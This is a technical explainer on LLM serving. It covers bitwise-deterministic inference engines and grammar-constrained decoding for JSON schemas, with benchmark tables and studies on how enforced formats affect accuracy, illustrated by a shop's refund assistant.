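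vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 were tested on an H200 GPU by computing the same logits in two ways and comparing every bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, both of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations passed every comparison, as did SGLang with the FlashAttention 3 kernels. With the Triton kernels, SGLang's deterministic mode passed all the batch-size tests, but only 3 of 384 results matched between prefill and decoding. With Gemma 3 4B, every configuration of both engines had mismatches, as this table of matching results shows.

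| Mode and attention kernels | Different batches | Prompt divided differently | Prefill or decoding | Cached or recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
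| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Some of Gemma's layers use only a limited window of earlier text. In both engines, the FlashAttention 3 kernels apply that limit only if the longest text in the batch requires it, and this choice also changes how they divide their sums. One customer's long message can therefore alter another's numbers, even in a supposedly invariant mode. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Different logits often produce the same token, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 2 model as validated, but no Gemma 3 model.

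The team's engine, also called Vosti, chooses its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to load. It reuses cached results only after checking that they came from exactly the same preceding tokens. It decides which cached results to reuse before registering any that the current step will produce.

A proof in two parts covers these rules. The first part shows that every number in the cache equals the one the server would get by processing the text from scratch. This is true of the empty cache at start-up, and each step preserves it. The second part shows that the kernels perform the same operations on a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 65,000. The proof still depends on unproven assumptions, including the correctness of the compiler, the GPU and the link between its two parts.

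Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200 NVL GPU, with four requests at a time and up to 16,000 tokens already in the cache, it decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but its prefill was slower than both vLLM's and SGLang's. In a simulation of four AI agents working at once, each with a 16,000-token prompt and six turns of 768 output tokens, Vosti finished the sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either engine's ordinary mode. Vosti's guarantee is the best supported of those described here, but it covers the narrowest range of systems because Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models.

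### What engines and commercial services offer

Both vLLM and SGLang leave determinism off by default. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still labelled beta, though it runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware and its validated models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. In an older version of the documentation, vLLM's developers told users that a live server couldn't give reproducible results because its scheduling was almost impossible to make deterministic. According to the current *Reproducibility* page, a live server can give reproducible results with batch invariance switched on, as long as the hardware and the vLLM version stay the same.

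In an engine's ordinary mode, a seed fixes the random draws but not the logits. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* guide says that in deterministic mode the same seed will always produce the same response. The seed is 42 unless a request specifies another. An operator might not expect that a customer who asks for a second version of a reply will get the first one again, even at a high temperature, unless the wrapper changes the seed.

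Customers of commercial services can't turn on batch-invariant kernels, because only the server's operator can do that. They have only the limited promises about seeds described earlier. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues, which found that every hosted model it tested gave varying output, with gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst possible task results across repeated runs. A developer who needs bitwise determinism currently has the most control when running an open-weight model on an engine with one of these modes.

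### What identical output is good for

Determinism makes some faults much easier to find. If a bug appears only when a request shares its batch with certain others, an engineer may never see it again on an ordinary server. Regression tests, which check that a change to the software hasn't altered its behaviour, also become simpler. The shop could save 500 customer messages with the assistant's replies, then run the messages again after rewriting its payment code. If the model, the prompts and the server are the same, any reply that differs points to a fault. On an ordinary server, somebody would have to work out which differences came only from rounding.

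For an audit, the shop could regenerate a disputed refusal to show that its system produced that text. It would have to keep the exact prompt, the seed, the model, the engine version and the same type of GPU. If it only needs a record of the answer, storing the original reply is much cheaper.

Determinism matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model generates replies, a program scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring replies more likely. Repeatable replies let researchers compare two training runs without wondering whether a difference came from rounding. LMSYS and the developers of the training framework slime trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical training curves. To do this, they also had to make the training software deterministic. Slime's *Reproducibility* guide lists the settings for both the serving engine and the training software.

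Even when two runs match exactly, the serving engine and the training software may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The training software then adjusts a model that differs slightly from the one that wrote the replies, and this error could be identical in both runs. LMSYS listed removing this mismatch as future work.

Determinism also doesn't prevent wrong answers. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zero for every logit would satisfy their definition. If a deterministic refund assistant wrongly refuses a refund for the broken kettle, it will do so every time it receives the same request.

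Determinism also covers only identical prompts, so a reworded complaint may still get a different decision. A deterministic engine may also give different answers to identical messages if the wrapper adds the current time to every prompt, because the shop then never sends the same prompt twice.

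## Forcing output to fit a JSON schema

Even if the refund assistant returns the same reply every time, the payment program still has to find the decision and the amount in it. Programs usually exchange data as JSON, a text format made of named fields, quoted strings, numbers and brackets. The shop's record might be `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 80, "reason": "arrived broken"}`. The shop's JSON schema might require `decision` to be one of two words and `amount` to be a number.

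A developer can put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it, but models often don't. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this approach with Llama-3.1-8B on function calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Only 62% of the replies had correct syntax. The model often added an explanation or used the wrong type of value. Constrained decoding raised the figure to 100%.

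### Blocking tokens one step at a time

The software that enforces the format is called a grammar engine. It works as follows:

1. Before the reply starts, the engine compiles the schema into a finite automaton or a grammar, two ways of representing what may come next.
2. It tracks the parser state, which is the position that the text so far has reached in those rules.
3. From that state it computes a token mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as permitted or blocked.
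4. It sets the logits of all blocked tokens to minus infinity.
5. Softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero and renormalises the rest, so the permitted tokens keep their proportions to one another.
6. The software picks a permitted token, by greedy decoding or by sampling, and the engine advances the state.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the model produces the token that ends the text, which the mask permits only when the record is complete. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) define the mask exactly in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. If x is the text so far, the mask permits a token v when some further text y exists such that x, v and y together fit the format.

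For a small example, take the value of `decision`, which may be only `"approve"` or `"deny"`, including the quotation marks. Assume that the vocabulary has eight tokens: `"`, `app`, `rove`, `den`, `y`, `y"`, `Sure` and an end token. The automaton has a state for each stage of spelling the two values, and these are the states that the tokens can reach:

| Text so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|
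| (nothing) | `"` |
| `"` | `app`, `den` |
| `"app` | `rove` |
| `"approve` | `"` |
| `"den` | `y`, `y"` |
| `"deny` | `"` |
| `"approve"` or `"deny"` | end token |

Suppose the logits after the opening quotation mark are 3 for `Sure`, 2 for `app`, 1 for `den` and 0 for each of the other five tokens. Without a mask, the probabilities would be 57% for `Sure`, 21% for `app` and 8% for `den`, with the other five sharing the remaining 14%. The mask leaves only `app` and `den`, which rise to 73% and 27%. If the software picks `app`, the mask forces the next two tokens, and the value can only be `"approve"`.

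The model put less than a third of its probability on the two permitted tokens, but the finished record doesn't show this. Even with the mask, the choice between `app` and `den` can still vary from run to run.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Real vocabularies have many tokens like `y"`, which contains the last letter of a word and the quotation mark that closes the string. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, give the example of the string `"I am Van"`, which a model might write as the two tokens `"I am` and ` Van"`. Neither token corresponds to exactly one symbol of the JSON grammar.

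An engine that compared whole tokens with the next grammar symbol would wrongly block `y"`. The model could still write `"deny"` with two tokens, but it would lose a spelling that the format allows. The engine therefore has to follow each token through the automaton character by character. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the rule:

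permitted(q) = all tokens w for which δ*(q, w) is a live state

Here q is the current state, and δ*(q, w) is the state after reading every character of w. A state is live if the text can still be completed from there. After `"den`, reading `y"` leads to the finished state, but reading `rove` does not lead to a live state.

Li and colleagues report that the Syncode engine considers only the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through. Tokens can contain only part of a character, because an accented letter or an emoji takes up several bytes. XGrammar handles this by matching bytes instead of characters. Li and colleagues split text into symbols using software that assumed each character fitted in one token, so it rejected some valid text.

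### Why nested records need a stack

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. Suppose the shop sells gift boxes that may contain other gift boxes, and its records nest lists in the same way. A record that starts with `[[[` needs three closing brackets, and one that starts with a hundred opening brackets needs a hundred. A developer could write out separate states for every depth up to ten, but then the shop couldn't record a box nested eleven deep.

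A context-free grammar solves this with rules that can refer to themselves. One rule might define a box as an opening bracket, any number of items or boxes, and a closing bracket. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. When it enters an inner box, it saves its place in the outer one on the stack. When the inner box closes, it removes the top entry from the stack and continues from the saved place.

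Many practical schemas are not recursive, so an engine can turn them into a finite automaton. JSON in general allows lists and objects nested to any depth, so handling it requires a stack to track the nesting.

### Keeping the cost per token low

The simplest engine tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. When Dong and colleagues did this for general JSON with Llama 3.1's vocabulary, computing each mask of allowed tokens took 65.8 milliseconds. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 6 milliseconds per token in their serving tests.

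Outlines, an open-source library, builds a table in advance that lists the permitted tokens for each state, so finding them during generation takes constant time on average, according to *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Willard and Louf describe the library's method in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023). The table takes time to build and uses memory, about 50 megabytes for a Python grammar. A pushdown automaton's stack can take unlimited forms, so no table can list them all.

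XGrammar works out in advance whether a token is permitted when that doesn't depend on the whole stack. Inside a string, the token `app` is always permitted, whatever surrounds the string. The token `"]` closes the string and then a list, so the engine must look further down the stack to see whether the string is in a list. With Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens depend on the stack in this way. XGrammar cuts that number to 120 by working out beforehand what can follow each rule. It stores the results for the other tokens and computes masks on the CPU while the GPU runs the model.

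These and other changes cut the time per mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. Dong and colleagues measured this on an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor with an Nvidia RTX 4090. In a serving test with a JSON schema, the time per token rose from 6.2 milliseconds without XGrammar to 6.3 with it for a single request, and from 9.0 to 9.2 for a batch of 16. However, XGrammar compiles its grammars ahead of time, which *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes as unsuitable when new schemas arrive while the server is running.

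Sun and colleagues' engine, Formatron, uses a parsing method that J. Earley published in 1970. The parser keeps a set of items for each position in the text. Each item records a grammar rule, how much of it the text has matched and where the match began. For example, a grammar might define S as A followed by B, A as the letter "a" and B as the letter "b". The parser first predicts that S must start with A, and so with "a". When it reads "a", it marks A as complete and moves to the point in S where B must follow. Reading "b" completes both B and S.

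An ordinary Earley parser keeps all its old items, even those it no longer needs. Formatron removes the unneeded items during generation. Different texts then often leave the parser in the same state, so the engine can reuse a mask it has already computed. On an RTX 3090 with Llama-3-8B, Formatron processed 8,208 tokens a second under JSON schemas, compared with 2,796 for XGrammar. These rates probably measure the grammar engine alone, since a model of that size would generate far more slowly on that card. XGrammar was faster on general JSON with two of the four models. Pruning reduced peak memory by only about 1%, so its main benefit seems to be speed.

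Li and colleagues' method, parser stack classification, avoids testing individual tokens during generation. For each token, it builds a finite automaton that reads the parser's stack and accepts it only if the token is permitted, then merges these automata into one. At each generation step, the engine runs the merged automaton over the stack once and reaches a state that already has a complete mask attached. The method works only for deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two interpretations at once, but these include most programming languages and JSON schemas.

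The new method computed a mask in 2.3 microseconds on average across 1,000 JSON schemas with Llama 3's vocabulary, compared with 72.7 for LLGuidance, the fastest alternative tested. Both ran on one thread of an Intel Xeon Gold 6348. The difference is tiny for a single request, but a batch of 256 requests needs 256 masks per step, which would take one thread nearly 19 milliseconds with LLGuidance and 0.6 with the new method.

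In the same test, XGrammar took 26 milliseconds per mask, over 600 times the 40-microsecond upper limit that Dong and colleagues reported for JSON. Li and colleagues used a later version of XGrammar, a single thread and grammars converted from another format. An engine's published speed may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on a different grammar.

Parser stack classification also requires preparation, which takes an average of 28 seconds and 3 gigabytes of memory per JSON schema. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the method saves time overall only after about 25 seconds of generation. That suits the refund assistant, which uses one schema all day, but not a service where every customer brings a new schema. Preparing for SQL, a language for querying databases, took 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory.

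Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, compared engines on the same hardware, an Nvidia A100 running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one request at a time. These are the median times for function-call schemas:

| Engine | Compiling the schema | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms |
| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms |
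| Outlines | 3.48 s | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms |

Generation was faster with Guidance, which is built on LLGuidance, than with no constraint. When the format leaves only one possible continuation, as after `"app` in the example, Guidance adds it without having the model generate it. In this test, Guidance filled in about 16 of the 42 tokens in a typical reply. XGrammar couldn't run on the same serving software. In a separate test on slower software, XGrammar took 66.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 36.9 for Guidance.

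### Engines support different parts of JSON Schema

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and a grammar engine may support only some of them. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, company systems and function calls, then counted how many each engine accepted and how many led to a valid reply. They allowed each engine 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 to generate a reply. The open-source engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

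The table shows the results for function calls and for medium-sized schemas from GitHub, which have 30 to 100 fields. All percentages are shares of the whole collection.

| Engine | Function calls: valid reply | GitHub: schema accepted | GitHub: valid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 77% | 57% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% |
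| Outlines | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 13% | 12% |

Outlines did badly on the GitHub schemas mainly because it ran out of time. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to handle some common keywords, such as those that limit the length of a list. OpenAI rejected most of these schemas but produced a valid reply for 92% of those it accepted, a higher share than any other engine. Gemini scored 86% on function calls but supported under 1% of the GitHub schemas. The tested versions date from late 2024, and the engines have probably changed since. The benchmark also comes from the Guidance project's code repository, so Guidance's lead calls for some caution.

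A second test used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which supplies valid and invalid examples for each keyword. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks a valid example and under-constrained if it permits an invalid one. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 of the 43 categories but had compilation failures in only three. Guidance was under-constrained in one category and had compilation failures in 25.

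A compilation failure is usually safer than a silently ignored keyword, because the developer sees it before any customer does. Suppose the shop adds `"maximum": 50` to the amount field to cap automatic refunds at £50. An engine that rejects the keyword returns an error on the first test, while one that ignores it seems to work until the model writes an amount over the limit, such as 80. In the 2024 versions, only Guidance supported such limits on decimal numbers. The problem remains in some commercial services. Databricks' *Structured outputs* documentation states that its service doesn't enforce limits on the size of lists and objects or on length, including `maxLength`. It also allows at most 64 keys in a schema.

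Commercial services can fail on large schemas even when the schemas use only common keywords. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents. For company financial filings, which needed a schema with 369 fields, none of the output was valid.

### OpenAI's Structured Outputs

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says the feature ensures that replies always follow the developer's schema, so the model won't leave out a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list. The guide lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as one of the benefits.

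A developer can write the schema directly or define the record as a data type in code, using Pydantic in Python or Zod in JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the company's software libraries convert that type into a supported schema and turn the reply back into the same type. The payment program then receives an object with a decision and an amount, so it doesn't have to search for them in text.

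The feature accepts only a subset of JSON Schema. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* listed two restrictions when the feature launched in August 2024: every object had to forbid extra fields, and every field had to be required. If a customer doesn't give an order number, the model can't leave out a required field for it, so it may make up a number unless the schema allows another value, such as `null`. Another provider's documentation, SubQ's *Structured outputs*, recommends stating what to enter when information is missing.

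### Where the guarantee ends

Constrained decoding ensures at each step that the text could still become a valid record, but not that the model will finish the record. If the reply reaches its token limit, the shop may receive `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 8`, cut off before the zero in 80. A wrapper that repaired the record by adding the missing bracket would refund £8 instead of £80. Text fields without a length limit make this more likely, because the model can use up its tokens giving a reason for the refund.

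A model can also refuse a request on safety grounds. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field, so the wrapper can detect it without interpreting the text. A wrapper that looks only for the refund record won't find one.

Unsupported keywords are another gap, as with the £50 limit. Support can also depend on the software. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that some attempts at constrained decoding failed on ordinary GPUs until the researchers patched SGLang. The accuracy of one small model, SmolLM2, also differed between vLLM and SGLang. The paper recommends recording the exact model, tokenizer, engine, schema, hardware and patches with any test result.

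Finally, a record can fit the schema and still be wrong. `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 800, "reason": "arrived broken"}` fits the shop's original schema, although the kettle cost £80. *The Constraint Tax* warns that a constraint can turn a visible formatting failure into a wrong decision that looks valid. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes correct structure from correct content.

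### Validate, retry, then take a default

The wrapper therefore still needs to check the reply. SubQ tells developers to check for request errors, refusals, incomplete replies and truncation before they parse the JSON, and then validate the result in their own application. This advice is more cautious than OpenAI's, and the results in *JSONSchemaBench* support it, since even OpenAI's engine returned some invalid records for schemas it had accepted.

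In the refund assistant, a standard validator first checks the record against the full schema, including any keywords that the grammar engine ignores. Some of the validator's checks may be off by default. Geng and colleagues, for example, had to switch on checks for formats such as dates and email addresses in their Python validator. The wrapper then checks the values against the shop's data to confirm that the order exists and that the refund is no more than the customer paid.

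If a check fails, the wrapper can try again, but the right response depends on the failure:

| Failure | What the shop's wrapper does |
|---|---|
| The service is briefly unavailable | Waits, then sends the same request again |
| The reply reached the token limit | Retries once with a higher limit |
| The record fails validation | Retries with the validation error added to the prompt |
| The model refuses | Doesn't retry; sends the case to staff |
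| The service rejects the schema | Doesn't retry; alerts a developer |

Repeating the same request is useful only if the cause of the failure may have gone away. A deterministic server would return the same bad record again.

A fixed limit on attempts keeps the wrapper from retrying forever. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail only once in 8,000 cases. But failures are often related, since an unusually long complaint may exceed the length limit every time. The wrapper also needs an overall deadline, because three attempts of 20 seconds each would keep the customer waiting a minute. No money should be paid out until a record has passed every check, or a retry could pay the same refund twice.

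*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) gives pseudocode for a similar procedure. A small model generates a record at temperature zero, and the program validates it. If the record fails, a second small model tries to repair it. After a fixed number of rounds, the request goes to a larger model. The shop would need to change two parts of this before using it. Each round sends the first model the same request, which is useless on a deterministic server. The program also returns the larger model's answer without validating it, and has no instruction for what to do if that answer is unusable.

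The shop needs to decide on that last step in advance. When the attempts or the time run out, its wrapper could pass the case to the staff queue, as it would after any other breakdown, and record the outcome as "no decision". If the code entered "deny" instead, nobody reviewing the shop's records could tell the technical failure from a refusal by the assistant.

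## Whether a forced format makes answers worse

Constrained decoding sometimes blocks tokens the model needs to reach the right answer, so enforcing a format can change a record's content as well as its structure. Several studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much accuracy drops under a forced format and whether blocking tokens causes the drop.

### How masking distorts the choice

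Suppose the shop's schema allows only two values in the `reason` field, "damaged in transit" and "customer changed mind". The customer has written that the kettle arrived broken. Without a mask, the model starts this field with "customer" 60% of the time and "damaged" 40% of the time. After "customer", it usually writes "says it arrived broken", which is true but isn't on the list, and it writes "changed mind" only 10% of the time. After "damaged", it writes "in transit" 90% of the time.

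The mask permits both opening words because each can lead to a valid value, so the model still picks "customer" 60% of the time. After "customer", the mask allows only "changed mind", so in 60% of runs the shop records that the customer changed their mind. With greedy decoding, it would record this every time.

The wrapper could instead let the model write freely, discard any record that breaks the schema and repeat until one fits. This conditions the model's output on being valid. The model writes "customer changed mind" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "damaged in transit" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These sum to 0.42, so only 0.06 ÷ 0.42, or 14%, of the valid records would start with "customer".

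Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula for masking. If p(z) is the probability of a complete valid text z without a mask, then:

probability with masking = p(z) ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

Here α is the feasible mass at each step, meaning the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Conditioning uses a different divisor:

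probability with conditioning = p(z) ÷ (the sum of p over all valid texts)

Conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, so their relative probabilities don't change. Masking divides each text's probability by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, which favours texts with a likely opening that the model would rarely complete validly. If the rest of each phrase after the first word counts as one token, "customer changed mind" rises from 0.06 to 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.6, while "damaged in transit" rises only from 0.36 to 0.36 ÷ 0.9 = 0.4.

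Retrying takes 2.4 attempts on average in this example, but would take 10,000 if only one reply in 10,000 were valid. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls exact sampling from the conditioned distribution intractable and lists several methods that approximate it.

A format can also make answers worse without this kind of distortion. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and forced it to reply at once with a record containing only the answer. It wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. Every valid record here opens with the same characters, so the mask boosts them all equally through that opening, and perfect conditioning would probably have given much the same result. Reddy and colleagues blame the forced opening, which the model would rarely have written by itself and which may have disturbed its later predictions. A simpler explanation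 is that the format left no room for the last step of the calculation.

### The request or the enforcement

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and switching the mask on and off. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and each had a place for reasoning before the answer. The scorer looked for an answer even in replies that broke the format.

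*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a similar comparison for JSON, using 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and five random seeds. The table shows accuracy in both tests.

| Test | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six models | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
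| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Lee and colleagues found that merely asking for a format in the prompt accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. They compared 72 combinations of model, task and format, and 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the request alone was enough to produce it.

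Asking for a structured format seems to make answers worse by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form ones, and right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

In some cases, the mask lowered scores by more than the overall average. On the mathematics problems, requesting JSON lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. For SmolLM3-3B, the mask nearly doubled the loss, from 11.9 points to 22.8.

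Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models, and three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, so the team suspects that the newer model's training had concentrated on JSON.

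*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. Asking for JSON improved the scores of two of its three models, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. The evidence is weaker than in Lee and colleagues' study. Only Llama-3.1-8B had a very large loss, and the book describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisier than the others. The book also reports discarding a first run in which Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text, because the model's thinking mode was on and its long replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

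### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue from the masking formula that a suitable mask can't lower the probability of the correct answer. The probability with the mask equals the probability without it divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step, and that product can't exceed 1.

The proof compares the masked and unmasked models, given the same prompt and the same reasoning before the answer. It assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint and that the grader counts any answer in the wrong format as a failure.

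The shop's example meets these conditions if "damaged in transit" is the only correct value:

| Method | Correct value | Valid but wrong value | Invalid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Retrying until valid | 86% | 14% | 0% |

The proof holds here, since the mask raises the share of correct values from 36% to 40%. However, the proof compares masking with a single free attempt, so it doesn't show that masking is better than validating and retrying, which gets 86% right in this example.

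The assumption about grading matters even more. A staff member would accept "customer says it arrived broken" as a good reason. By that standard, a free attempt is right 90% of the time, and masking cuts this to 40%.

The proof also counts all failures equally, although a format check catches only invalid records. In the example, masking eliminates the invalid records, which were 58% of all replies, and raises the share of replies that are valid but wrong from 6% to 60%.

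Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and used an eleventh to extract answers from free text. With the prompt and expected format held fixed, masking almost always matched or improved accuracy. Some of the gains came almost entirely from the strict grading. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7%, but the parser had accepted only 0.2% of its unmasked replies. In the study, the parser often rejected replies because the model had written prose before the record or wrapped it in Markdown's code marks. The team notes that if such marks are acceptable, the schema must allow them too, or the mask will block acceptable replies and the proof will no longer apply.

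Scores also rose when the decoder was constrained by something known about the answer, such as its length. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Enforcing JSON made no difference to Llama3-8B's score when it reasoned in prose first, but requiring exactly four letters raised the score from 53.6% to 71.0%, the largest gain of this kind in the study. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the length rule, it answered "oyaa".

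### Small models

*The Constraint Tax* tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. It compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid records with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all replies.

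Those accuracy figures include correct answers in malformed records. If only usable records count, average accuracy fell just one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%, but the two Qwen2.5 models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2 gained.

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fit the schema whether or not the software enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when it did. Of the 104 wrong entries produced under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

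The masking formula makes this result surprising. If 91.5% of the free replies were correct and also fitted the mask, masking should have kept at least that many correct. The validator and the mask therefore probably accepted different texts, or some other part of the setup changed. For example, a JSON validator ignores spacing and the order of fields, while a grammar engine may allow only one arrangement. Nearly all the errors were in one field, so a problem with how the engine and the model handled that field seems more likely than a general loss of ability.

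Small models can also benefit from a mask. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a function call. With a mask from XGrammar, the average content score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.771 to 0.986 out of 1. The 3B version rose from 0.777 to 0.991, so the masked 1B model scored higher than the unmasked 3B model.

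Most of these tasks required the model to copy or arrange information, so a mask had little reasoning to disrupt. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as `"4.98"`. The mask forced them to write numbers, and their scores rose from 0 to 1.

The mask didn't help when a model left out part of the task. When asked to search the web and send an email, Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without a mask. The mask allowed this because the schema accepted a single call. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under XGrammar and received a full score, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The remaining errors were most common in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 0.943 with XGrammar, compared with 1.000 for Qwen3-4B.

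### Why the studies disagree

Qwen3-8B appears in all three of the main studies, and enforcing JSON had a different effect on it in each one:

| Study | Problems | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | School mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | School mathematics | 56.7% | 90.9% |

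Grading explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' parser could read only 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's unmasked replies, and the rest counted as wrong. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer in malformed replies too. Strict grading makes a mask look useful because every answer the mask makes readable counts in its favour. Lenient grading mainly shows how much the mask worsens the answers.

The 25-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B probably has a related cause. A working mask can't reduce the share of replies that are correct and already fit the grammar. So at least 25 points of the model's 80.5% must have come from correct replies that broke the enforced format, unless the grammar engine was faulty or the token limit cut off masked replies. The model may have worked through the problem in prose before writing the record, which a mask on the whole reply would prevent. This is a guess, because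 the book doesn't print the schema it used.

Another test in the same book fits this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote function calls, which need little step-by-step reasoning, and all of them were valid without a mask. Enforcing the schema left its accuracy unchanged at 55.5%.

Accuracy also depends on how much room the record leaves for reasoning. Lee and colleagues' formats all left some room, which may be why the mask added so little to the average loss. In a smaller comparison of four models, *The Constraint Tax* reports 26.8% accuracy for a schema that held only the answer and 36.5% for one that also had a field for reasoning.

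A mask can also conflict with the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those two words and allowed alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although the models could still express the same judgement.

Differences in grading and in how much room the models had to reason probably explain most of the conflict between the studies. The choice of model also has an effect, since Lee and colleagues didn't test Llama-3.1-8B, and the mask lowered the scores of their six models by very different amounts. A developer can't safely rely on a figure from any of these studies. The shop would have to run its own messages through its own model with the mask on and off, and count correct decisions separately from valid records.

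### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Most of these studies recommend letting the model reason in free text and enforcing the format only once it has an answer. In Reddy and colleagues' version, called draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a model first writes an unconstrained draft. The same model or a smaller one then receives the original prompt and the draft, and writes the record with the mask applied.

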